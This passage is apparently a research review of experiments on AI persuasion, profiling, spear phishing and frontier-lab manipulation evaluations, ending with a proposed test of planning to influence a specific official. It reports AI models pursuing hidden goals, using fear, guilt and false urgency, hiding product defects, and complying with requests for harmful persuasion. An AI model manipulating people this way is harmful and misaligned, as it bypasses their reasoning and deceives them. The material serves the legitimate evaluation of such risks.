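Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, an experimenter needs about

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of people's change in opinion. If s is 20 points, a two-point gain takes about 1,600 people per group, and a gain of 0.43 points takes about 34,000. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates with each version of GPT-4. Small experiments also tend to overstate the gains they do detect, because only an unusually large estimate will reach significance.

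The political experiments may not conflict, because a small positive effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured is within Salvi and colleagues' corrected range, and Argyle and colleagues' experiments would probably not have detected it.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an ad was or what they would pay, whereas the political experiments measured opinions before and after the message. People can rate a message highly without acting on it. In Caffier and colleagues' donation experiments, the correlations between ratings of a charity's post and the money it received were 0.34 and 0.38.

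The kind of personal information used does not fully explain why the experiments' results differ. Salvi and colleagues and Argyle and colleagues both used demographic and political details, but only Salvi and colleagues reported an advantage. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some harder-to-obtain information might work better, and people's own reasons for their beliefs are a plausible candidate. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots discussed 2,190 people's own conspiracy beliefs with them and weakened those beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models people's own reasons, and this added less than a point to the persuasive effect.

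One explanation for their result is that people's replies gave the untailored model much of the information a profile would contain. The conversations averaged seven turns, long enough for people to say what they objected to. A profile may therefore add little to a conversation. It might add more to a letter, where the writer gets no reply, though Argyle and colleagues' single messages showed no such benefit.

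A strong generic message also leaves less room for improvement. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise each message's main argument, the generic and tailored versions made largely the same case. If the best argument for a policy is the same for most readers, tailoring can change only the wording. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps, and by how much, instead of whether it can help.

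### What a wrong profile costs

A tailored message may persuade better than a generic one for reasons other than the profile's content. Asking a model to write for a particular reader might be enough to make its prose livelier. Researchers can test for this with a wrong-profile control, in which participants read a message tailored to somebody else.

Caffier and colleagues included this control in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person saw six social media posts appealing for cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was written for someone of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was written for someone quite different. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, the mismatched post would be one written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could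 keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

In both experiments, posts for the right profile raised more money than posts for the wrong one, but for different reasons. In the first, the right profile brought no significant gain over a generic post, and the wrong profile reduced donations. In the second, the right profile increased donations, and the wrong one barely reduced them.

| Second donation experiment | Right profile | Generic | Wrong profile |
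|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, people rated the AI's posts as less persuasive when the profile was wrong, and no more persuasive than generic ones when it was right. The profile did not significantly affect ratings of human-written posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more heavily than the human writers did, which made a mismatch stand out.

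The accuracy a profile needs therefore depends on whether the persuader wants larger donations or higher-rated posts. If a profile is right with probability p and otherwise completely wrong, the second experiment's figures imply an average donation of 11.0 + 2.7p% of the bonus, which exceeds the 11.1% for a generic post if p is above 4%. The average rating of an AI post would be 4.55 + 0.38p, which stays below the generic post's 4.94 even if the profile is always right. Neither calculation deserves much weight, because the donation gain is about a quarter of a cent.

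Caffier and colleagues' wrong profiles also reversed nearly everything about the person, whereas an inferred personality profile is more likely to be partly right. Suppose a persuader has one version of a message for people who score high on a trait and another for people who score low, and that the benefit of the right version grows in proportion to how far the person is from average. If r is the profile's correlation with the trait, people whom the profile places one standard deviation above average are really, on average, only r standard deviations above it. Choosing a version by the profile therefore gives, on average, r times the gain from knowing the trait exactly. At a correlation of 0.3, 70% of the benefit is lost. With a randomly chosen stranger's profile all of it is lost, and a reversed profile turns the full gain into an equal loss.

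Participants in the experiments on opinions, ads and donations supplied their own profile information. A profiler who has to infer a minister's personality from her speeches would have less accurate information, so even the positive results probably overstate what that profiler could achieve.

### When personality matching depends on the subject

Xu and colleagues ran three experiments, with 618 people in total, to test whether a message's topic affects how well personality matching works. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Only one of the four combinations of trait and topic worked as expected. Conscientious people liked the vaccine message written for them more than other people did.

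The failures may have occurred because GPT-4 weakened its argument when it matched the reader's supposed taste. For people low in openness, it described a watch that handles calls, payments and health data, but for people high in openness, it described "a timepiece of art" and said comparatively little about what the watch does. In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues required every version to cover the same main features, and personality matching then worked for several traits and subjects.

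They also found that some messages suit a subject so well that nearly everyone prefers them. People of all personalities tended to prefer an extraverted style for a music festival and an agreeable one for a charity. In the first experiment, the general preference for the down-to-earth vaccine message was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, larger than the effect of the one successful personality match, about 0.7.

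An experimenter could easily mistake such a preference for successful profiling. But these experiments measured how people compared messages, so they don't show whether either effect would occur when people make decisions with consequences.

### Giving an adversary the target's personality

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personality profiles help AI assistants influence people's choices. In the study, 120 people talked with AI assistants about four decisions: whom to hire, which files a coding program could access, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. In one of those two, the assistant also received the person's Big Five scores and their answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing.

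The adversarial assistants succeeded 65% of the time when nobody intervened. A second model, called a warden, watched the conversation and privately warned the user, which cut the success rate to 30%. Having a profile did not significantly change the success rate for any of the four decisions. The rate was 20 percentage points higher with a profile for the board pitch, 19 points lower for hiring, and nearly the same for the other two. The four differences average about one point.

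However, the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. Each decision involved about 60 adversarial conversations, roughly half of them with a profile, which gives a margin of error of around 25 percentage points. Averaging over all four decisions narrows this to about 13 points. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which other models played the targets, and again found no evidence that profiles helped. Simulated targets may not respond to flattery or pressure as people do, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of conversations with people would be.

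Still, the adversary had the target's own questionnaire scores, which a profiler would want, and a hidden goal to use them for. With the same 120 people, the warden had a detectable effect, but any effect of the profile was too small to detect.

### Advertising and phishing in the field

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested real ads on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom, rather than using experiment participants, who know that researchers are watching and usually read what they are given. Three models wrote versions tailored to women, men, young adults and older adults. The tailored ads got no more likes, shares or comments than a generic ad, and for some groups certain kinds of tailoring got fewer.

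Meta's software selects who sees each ad, even in a test, so these results combine the effect of the message with the effect of its delivery. Age and gender are also very limited profiles. But the experiment gives another reason to doubt ratings. When El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed people about the same ads, respondents' preferences did not reliably match what users did. When respondents judged what other older adults would like, they favoured the one style that had significantly reduced older adults' engagement.

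Phishing experiments measure behaviour more directly, and in them personal information does seem to help. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared click rates among 101 participants. Of those who received generic emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for personalised messages from human experts, 54% for those from a fully automated AI system, and 56% for those from AI with human help. The AI system's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

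With about 25 people per group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of around 20 points. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show that AI and human experts are equally good. The published summary doesn't report whether people with accurate profiles clicked more than people with inaccurate ones. That comparison would be the best evidence that accuracy mattered.

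Researchers at TU Berlin and other institutions ran a field experiment with about 7,700 recipients at a partner university, as part of the university's security training (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Type of message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
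| Personalised automatically | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for automatic personalisation, but the groups they compared contained different people. Everyone who received an automatically personalised message had some public information online. Most recipients of generic messages seem to have had none, and they clicked only 3.2% or 4.0% of the time. The 10.0% is also a share of messages sent, while the other rates are shares of messages delivered, but this makes little difference.

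A fairer comparison includes only people with public information, and Czybik and colleagues divided these people into three groups by how much was available. With the groups weighted equally, the average click rate was 10.4% for automatically personalised messages, 6.8% for generic AI-written ones and 4.9% for generic hand-written ones. The generic rates are rough because they come from small subgroups, but they suggest that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 1.5 to 2, rather than by nearly 3.

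Hand-written personalised messages did much better than automated ones in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, unlike in Heiding and colleagues'. Given the small number of messages, the true click rate for the hand-written ones was probably between 17% and 34%. Czybik and colleagues used small open models and say that better models might do as well as the human writers.

People with the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of automatically personalised messages, compared with about 12% for people with little or a moderate amount. The people in the first group may be more used to unsolicited mail, or the models may have made poor use of the extra material. Either way, this result is a poor basis for assuming that ministers, who have far more public information about them than university staff do, would be especially easy targets.

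### Dossiers and psychological profiles

The phishing experiments used dossiers of facts about a person, such as their job and activities, rather than psychological profiles. News reports often call both "profiles", but they help a persuader in different ways. A message that mentions someone's real project looks like ordinary work mail whatever their temperament, while a psychological profile is supposed to show which arguments will convince them.

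| What the persuader knew | Experiment | Outcome | Gain over an untailored message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme personality trait | Matz and colleagues | Price people said they would pay | $117 for a trip; about $5 for trainers (not significant) |
| Big Five scores and relevant experience | Wachowiak and colleagues | Choice after a conversation | −19 to +20 points, none significant |
| Demographics and political affiliation | Salvi and colleagues | Agreement after a debate | 49% higher odds, not significant |
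| Demographics and politics | Argyle and colleagues | Opinion | No clear gain |
| Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Caffier and colleagues | Donation | None significant, then 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |
| Public facts about the person | Czybik and colleagues | Click on a link | About 4 to 6 points among similar people |

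The clearest effects on behaviour come from dossiers of facts about a person, and no experiment here shows that a psychological profile changed what people did. These results don't establish that dossiers work better than psychological profiles, because the experiments measured different outcomes, and clicking on a link is much easier than changing a view on immigration. None of the experiments gave some persuaders a dossier and others a psychological profile and then measured the same behaviour.

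Information about someone's state at that moment might also be more useful than either. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that could sometimes read their heart rate and pupil size from a headset. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had these signals and 26% when it did not. The sample is tiny, and when the chatbot had the signals it was also told to judge the person's mood and adjust its tone. Those instructions might have made it more persuasive even with no signals, or with signals from someone else.

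The participants in these experiments were members of the public and university staff, so the persuader behind an untailored message usually knew almost nothing about them. A fair test for a finance minister would compare a message based on a profile with one from someone who has already read her voting record, and none of these experiments did that.

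## How current capability evaluations measure manipulation

AI companies run persuasion experiments to help decide whether a new model needs safeguards before its release. Tests used for this decision are called capability evaluations. They measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, and the company compares the result with a limit it set in advance.

The choice of test determines which dangers the company can notice. If the company tests how much a model influences the average stranger, it could clear a model that is unremarkable in conversation but writes excellent plans for influencing a particular finance minister.

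### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the rules it applies to its most capable models. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it. The change must also be likely to cause severe, large-scale harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

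The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model can reach the critical level between rounds of tests. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts look more closely at the risk. They may add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards and a written safety case before its release outside the company.

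Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model at this level because, it argues, manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons are plausible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and opponents can see and answer, but less convincing for private messages to one minister during a bank run, when she may decide within hours and nobody else sees them.

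The threshold also covers only people who talk to the model themselves. It would not cover the minister if a lobbyist asked a model how to win her over and then used the advice at lunch with her.

### The 10,101-person study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method behind the company's tests and applies it to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine experiments, one on each of three topics in each country, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

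Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. With half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. With the other half, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

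Participants then gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. They believed some of these choices would cost them part of their bonus, and learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Subject | Choice | Possible actions | Results compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a national policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more signatures, with no clear gain in donations |
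| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | See an adviser; invest a bonus | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest, with no clear gain in requests for advice |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | See an adviser; give up part of a bonus for a trial | The manipulative version reversed more beliefs, the other version strengthened fewer, and neither clearly changed behaviour |

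Measuring behaviour is better than asking people how persuasive they found a message, but every result depends on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards contained reviews from a supposed focus group and worked better than the cards on the other two subjects. The model may therefore have done poorly on health partly because it was compared with more persuasive cards. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it dull, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

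Results differed by country on every measure, mostly because India differed from the UK and the US. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, although the conversations and cards strengthened their beliefs less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a company can't test a model on one subject in one country and assume the result holds elsewhere. If a country's average doesn't carry over to other countries, there is little reason to expect it to describe one minister.

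Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents the study as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but notes that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has published the materials, so others can repeat the experiments. It plans to study deeply held personal beliefs, audio, video and models that can act on their own next.

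### Manipulating often and manipulating successfully

Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often a model manipulates (propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They regard manipulation as harmful even if it fails, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason.

A second language model measured propensity by searching the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not.

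The model manipulated more than three times as often in the first case, but it was no more successful at changing views on public policy. Either most of its influence came from ordinary argument, or the extra manipulation put off about as many people as it persuaded. We can't tell which from the efficacy figures, because they include every change of mind, whether it was caused by a sound argument or a trick.

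People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other people or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tactics they checked.

### The Gemini reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation or come near the alert threshold. The evidence came from an experiment with 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a model that had been given manipulative instructions and 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than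 the older model, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance from an experiment of this size. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that, on one measure, the estimated odds of people switching sides more than doubled from the old model to the new one. The margins of error were so wide that even this increase could have been chance.

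Suppose, for example, that 15 of 50 people switch sides after talking to an old model and 23 of 50 do after talking to a new one. The odds of switching are 15/35 with the old model and 23/27 with the new one, roughly double. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the true odds with the new model could be slightly lower than with the old one or more than four times as high.

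Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive. That is a fair reading of the estimates, but they are too uncertain to support much confidence either way. The later study of 10,101 people doesn't resolve this because it did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief compared with people who had no AI. This is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. How many more people the model sways at that ratio depends on how many switch sides without it. If 20% switch after reading cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 47% switch after talking to the model. If only 2% switch after reading cards, about 7% do after talking to the model. The 3.6 figure is also the highest of several results, so the typical effect was smaller.

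Google DeepMind doesn't run the full experiment for every model. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. That is sensible if persuasiveness improves with general ability, but Hackenburg and colleagues showed experimentally that instructions alone can change how persuasive a model is. The figure of 3.6 also describes an earlier generation. The company's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

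### OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, listed persuasion among the dangers to measure before a release. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, when it revised the framework to concentrate on capabilities whose harm would be severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

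Anthropic published an experiment in April 2024 that measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument written by one of its models. But in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a similar role to OpenAI's framework, the company said persuasion was not yet well enough understood to include in its commitments. Under these two documents, neither company had to measure persuasion before releasing a model.

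OpenAI's approach depends on catching misuse after it starts. Investigators have a reasonable chance of noticing a network of fake accounts, but much less chance of noticing one conversation about how to approach a minister, because much of what a lobbyist would ask for looks like ordinary meeting preparation.

European rules come closer to covering the manipulation of a single decision-maker. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four kinds of risk that companies with the most powerful models should assess. The code's description of this risk includes targeting large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and mentions personalised targeting. The code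 calls for up-to-date model evaluations but leaves companies to design them. Testing a model on strangers recruited online addresses the risk to large populations but reveals little about the risk to high-stakes decision-makers.

Akbulut and colleagues say they didn't use the legal standard of significant harm because inflicting such harm on participants would be unethical. They measured small changes instead, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society. This reasoning works for mass manipulation, but when the target is a minister, the harm comes from the importance of one decision. An experiment that offers a three-dollar bonus can't reproduce those stakes.

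### Willingness to attempt persuasion

Kowal and colleagues, whose work on this comes mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, test whether a model will try to persuade a simulated user when instructed to. The subjects in their test, first released in August 2025, range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment. The test doesn't measure whether the attempts succeed, because trying to recruit real people to terrorism would be unethical.

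The test was prompted by a gap in models' safety training. Leading models almost always refused to help someone commit a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

In the February 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases on the most clearly harmful subjects. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, including one that called the exercise a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

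Outside testers hired by Google DeepMind had more reassuring results, with few overtly harmful replies. They gave a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. The two tests used different prompts, and the model's settings can also change the results greatly. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one.

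Refusals would offer the finance minister little protection in any case. Kowal and colleagues highlight August 2025 results for four models, which attempted persuasion almost every time when the subject was merely controversial. That is defensible, since people often argue about budgets, but it means safety training against extreme requests won't stop someone from using a model to plan how to change her mind on a tax.

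### Tests with simulated targets

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use another model as the target. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a codeword game that OpenAI developed. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret word. It can't say the word first, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small model, Grok 3 Mini. The older Grok 4 had won 13%.

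xAI describes the game as a particularly simple test of manipulation and concludes that a model that plays it badly doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That would follow if skill at the game were necessary for persuading people. But steering a conversation towards a word is an odd task, and a model could be bad at it and still write a convincing letter to a minister.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, give a further reason to doubt conclusions from a single task. They tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, a model sells a product to a scripted buyer and may hide the product's defects. In another, it argues for a false claim in front of three model jurors. The other four involve dividing resources, contributing to a common fund, choosing between job candidates on a committee, and sorting a user's email.

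They ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The rankings for debating and selling were partly reversed, with a correlation of −0.54.

With only six models, a single correlation is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.60 or stronger, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The average is more informative, because a general tendency to manipulate would have raised all ten correlations. The settings also measure different things, which may explain some of the mismatch. The debate score depends on how far the jurors' beliefs moved, and the sales score on how many misleading answers the seller gave.

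Zaman and colleagues also changed the instructions, the rewards and the difficulty of succeeding honestly. Difficulty mattered most when manipulation meant distorting facts, as in selling a defective product. Instructions and rewards mattered most when manipulation meant misrepresenting what the model would do. Before running the email setting, they correctly predicted that it would follow the second pattern. An evaluator who varied only the instructions would therefore underestimate how readily some models mislead a buyer.

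*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to profiling. It contains 1,000 invented people, five for each of 200 disputed factual claims. Each person has a private history that explains their view of the claim, a public profile and a few past posts. The persuader must convince the person of the judgment that the evidence supports.

Zhuang and colleagues designed these characters because people with the same opinion may need different arguments. Two people may both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because they had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade only the first. A useful profile of a minister should reveal such reasons, which a list of her traits or positions might miss.

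DeepSeek was the persuader in all three methods tested. In the simplest, it wrote a message directly from the context. In another, it first inferred the target's beliefs and desires. In the most successful, it adjusted its arguments to the target's estimated stance as the conversation went on.

| Model playing and judging the target | Direct message | Inferring beliefs and desires | Adjusting to the target's stance |
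|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20% | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 35% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The methods ranked in the same order each time, which suggests that a simulated target can help compare them. But the best method's success rate ranged from 10% to 49% depending on which model played and judged the target, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a method would work on people.

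### What each test covers

| Test | Target | Known individual? | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Real people | No, strangers recruited online | One conversation | Average effect compared with reading cards |
| Kowal and colleagues | Simulated user | No | A conversation | How often the model tries |
| xAI | Another model | No | One game of up to 15 turns | Share of games won |
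| Zaman and colleagues | Mostly other models, and a scripted buyer | No | Negotiating, debating, selling or office work | How much the model manipulates in each setting |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Simulated people | Invented, with a public profile and posts | One conversation, sometimes planned turn by turn | Share of targets who accept a claim |

None of these tests requires a model to profile a real, specific person and plan how to influence them. Zhuang and colleagues come closest, but the planning in their test covers only what to say next, not which messenger to use or when to approach the target. Both could matter more to a minister than the wording.

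In their test with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues studied the model as the manipulator and state that they did not assess its use as a tool for other influence campaigns. They suggest that future research examine highly personalised manipulation. A low score on their test is therefore evidence about a chatbot that talks to the public, but only indirect evidence about a model that drafts plans for someone else.

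### Why a simulated target may mislead

A simulated person in a benchmark faces no consequences for accepting an argument, such as losing money or making a colleague feel betrayed. A real minister who changes her position may have to explain it to her party, so she may not change it even if she privately finds the argument convincing.

Models playing the target can also be too easy to persuade. On three older benchmarks that Zhuang and colleagues used for comparison, simulated targets gave in between 65% and 100% of the time. The characters Zhuang and colleagues created resisted more, partly because an attempt counted as a success only if the character accepted the claim explicitly and without conditions. A harder benchmark isn't necessarily more realistic, since its designers can make it harder just by changing the rules.

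More detailed characters seem to behave more consistently. When a character had a full history, its description supported 85% of what it said about its own past and views, compared with 63% when it had only a basic identity and opinion. DeepSeek produced and scored these conversations, so the figures may overstate its performance, but human readers who did not know which benchmark a conversation came from also found the detailed characters' reasons more personal. These results don't show that the characters react as living people would.

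The persuader may also behave differently with simulated users. In Google DeepMind's research, Gemini used more manipulative tactics against them than against real participants, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how the two groups converse. An evaluator using only simulations would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people.

In a simulation of a real minister, unlike one of an invented character, the model playing her and the model planning how to approach her would both rely on her speeches and press coverage. If both wrongly concluded from this material that she was vain and responded to praise, a plan to flatter her would still succeed in the simulation.

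## How to test planning for targeted persuasion

Researchers could test directly whether a model can plan to influence a particular person, and much of the design already exists in separate parts. They would recruit consenting participants who have a public record. A model would profile the participants, forecast their decisions and plan messages to them. Human planners would then plan the same messages with and without the model. Each stage needs its own criterion, baseline and condition for failure.

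| Stage | Criterion | Baseline | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile accuracy | Participants' questionnaires and ratings by people who know them | A typical profile for someone of the same party and office | Its profiles are no more accurate than the typical one, or only when it knows the name |
| Prediction | Decisions made after the model's training ended | Party, office and past positions | Adding the profile corrects no errors |
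| Plan value | What participants choose after a message | Messages planned from public facts alone, and from a wrong profile | The right profile does no better than either |
| Uplift | The same choices, after messages planned by people | Planners with web search but no model | Planners with the model do no better |

A difference that misses statistical significance isn't enough to show "no better." *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure how much AI helps people do harm. It recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance what size of benefit would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If the true benefit is zero, a study needs about 430 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations. A study that neither finds a benefit nor rules one out is inconclusive,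 and a company shouldn't present it as evidence of safety.

### Profile accuracy

Each participant fills in a long personality questionnaire, and several colleagues or friends rate the participant on the same traits. The model rates those traits using only the participant's public record. Comparing a model's ratings with self-reports is standard practice. The proposed test applies this to current and former officeholders, adds the ratings from colleagues and friends, and has the model rate every record a second time with the names removed.

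With 100 participants, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. Profiles with a correlation of 0.11 would be nearly worthless, while 0.47 would match some of the better results for ordinary people. With 400 participants, the interval narrows to about 0.21 to 0.39.

Scoring records with and without names shows how much the model relies on what it recalls about people's reputations. Unlike a human rater, a model can score the same record twice without remembering its first attempt. Suppose knowing the names raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 people per arm if each arm had different participants. If the model scores everyone both ways and its two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, about 270 people in total are enough.

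Several acquaintances are much better than one. If any two of them agree at 0.4, one person's rating has a reliability of 0.4, while the average of four has a reliability of

(4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.73

Participants will tend to nominate people who like them, so researchers could ask each politician for at least one rater from another party.

For the baseline, the model writes a second profile from the participant's party, office, age and gender alone. If that profile matches the questionnaires as well as the first, the speeches and interviews did not make the first profile more accurate.

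### Predicting decisions

The researchers fix the model version, block its web access and record its forecasts before each decision. Kreutner and colleagues' simulation of the European Parliament already used votes from after the model's stated cut-off date. The proposed test adds a direct comparison between two sets of forecasts from the same model. One set uses the participant's party, office and past positions, and the other also uses the profile from the accuracy stage.

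Only the decisions on which the two sets of forecasts disagree can show which set is better. If the forecasts made with the profile are right in 60% of those, researchers need about 194 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the profile's advantage. If the forecasts disagree on one decision in ten, researchers need about 1,940 decisions, or roughly 20 from each of 100 participants. They need more if many of the disagreements concern the same few votes, so recruiting from many councils would be better than recruiting every member of one.

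Participants shouldn't see the forecasts until they have decided. A councillor who reads a forecast that she will back down may refuse to, which would make an otherwise correct forecast wrong.

### Whether the right profile makes a better plan

Caffier and colleagues have published most of the design for this stage, including the wrong-profile control and a choice with real money. Their participants didn't know which posts were tailored to them. A test of planning should keep these features but change what the planner knows.

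The wrong profile should be taken from someone of the same party and office as the politician, rather than made by reversing nearly everything about them, so that only the personal part is wrong. The planner without a profile should still be given the participant's party, office and past positions, which any lobbyist would know. Both proposed changes would make the test harder to pass.

Because participants in Caffier and colleagues' experiments split a single bonus, an extra cent for one charity also meant a cent less for another or for the participant. Separate choices would avoid this trade-off. For example, a participant could choose which of two charities receives $20 from the researchers, or which of two books the researchers send to a local library. No choice should involve the participant's official duties.

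Planning covers more than wording, and researchers could test the rest by having the model choose from a fixed menu. Suppose they write six true arguments for one of the charities, and the model picks two and puts them in order. It also chooses which of three researchers signs the message and whether it arrives in the morning or the evening. That makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 180 possible plans. Because people wrote all the text, a gain could not come from the model's fluent prose.

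A model that has to choose from the menu can't show that it would have thought of a better argument. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who had run studies of AI assistance discuss this kind of problem. One points out that finding no benefit on one pathway doesn't rule out a benefit on others. An extra arm could let the model write freely, with a person checking each message before it goes out.

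### How many people the messages need

If d is the difference between two kinds of message, measured in standard deviations of people's responses, the sample-size formula already used for the persuasion experiments becomes

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 15.7/d² people per group. That is 1,570 people per group for a difference of 0.1 and about 390 for 0.2. The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², because the difference has a standard error of √(2/n) with n people per group, and it must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power).

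Sending each participant several messages of both kinds reduces these numbers a great deal, because each person then serves as their own comparison. The total number of people becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × [2(1 − ρ)/k + τ²] / d²

where k is the number of messages of each kind, ρ is the correlation between one person's responses to different messages, and τ is how much the true benefit varies from person to person. The table assumes that ρ is 0.5.

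| Design | People needed in total, d = 0.1 | People needed in total, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one message each | 3,140 | 780 |
| Same people, one message of each kind | 785 | 196 |
| Same people, ten of each kind | 79 | 20 |
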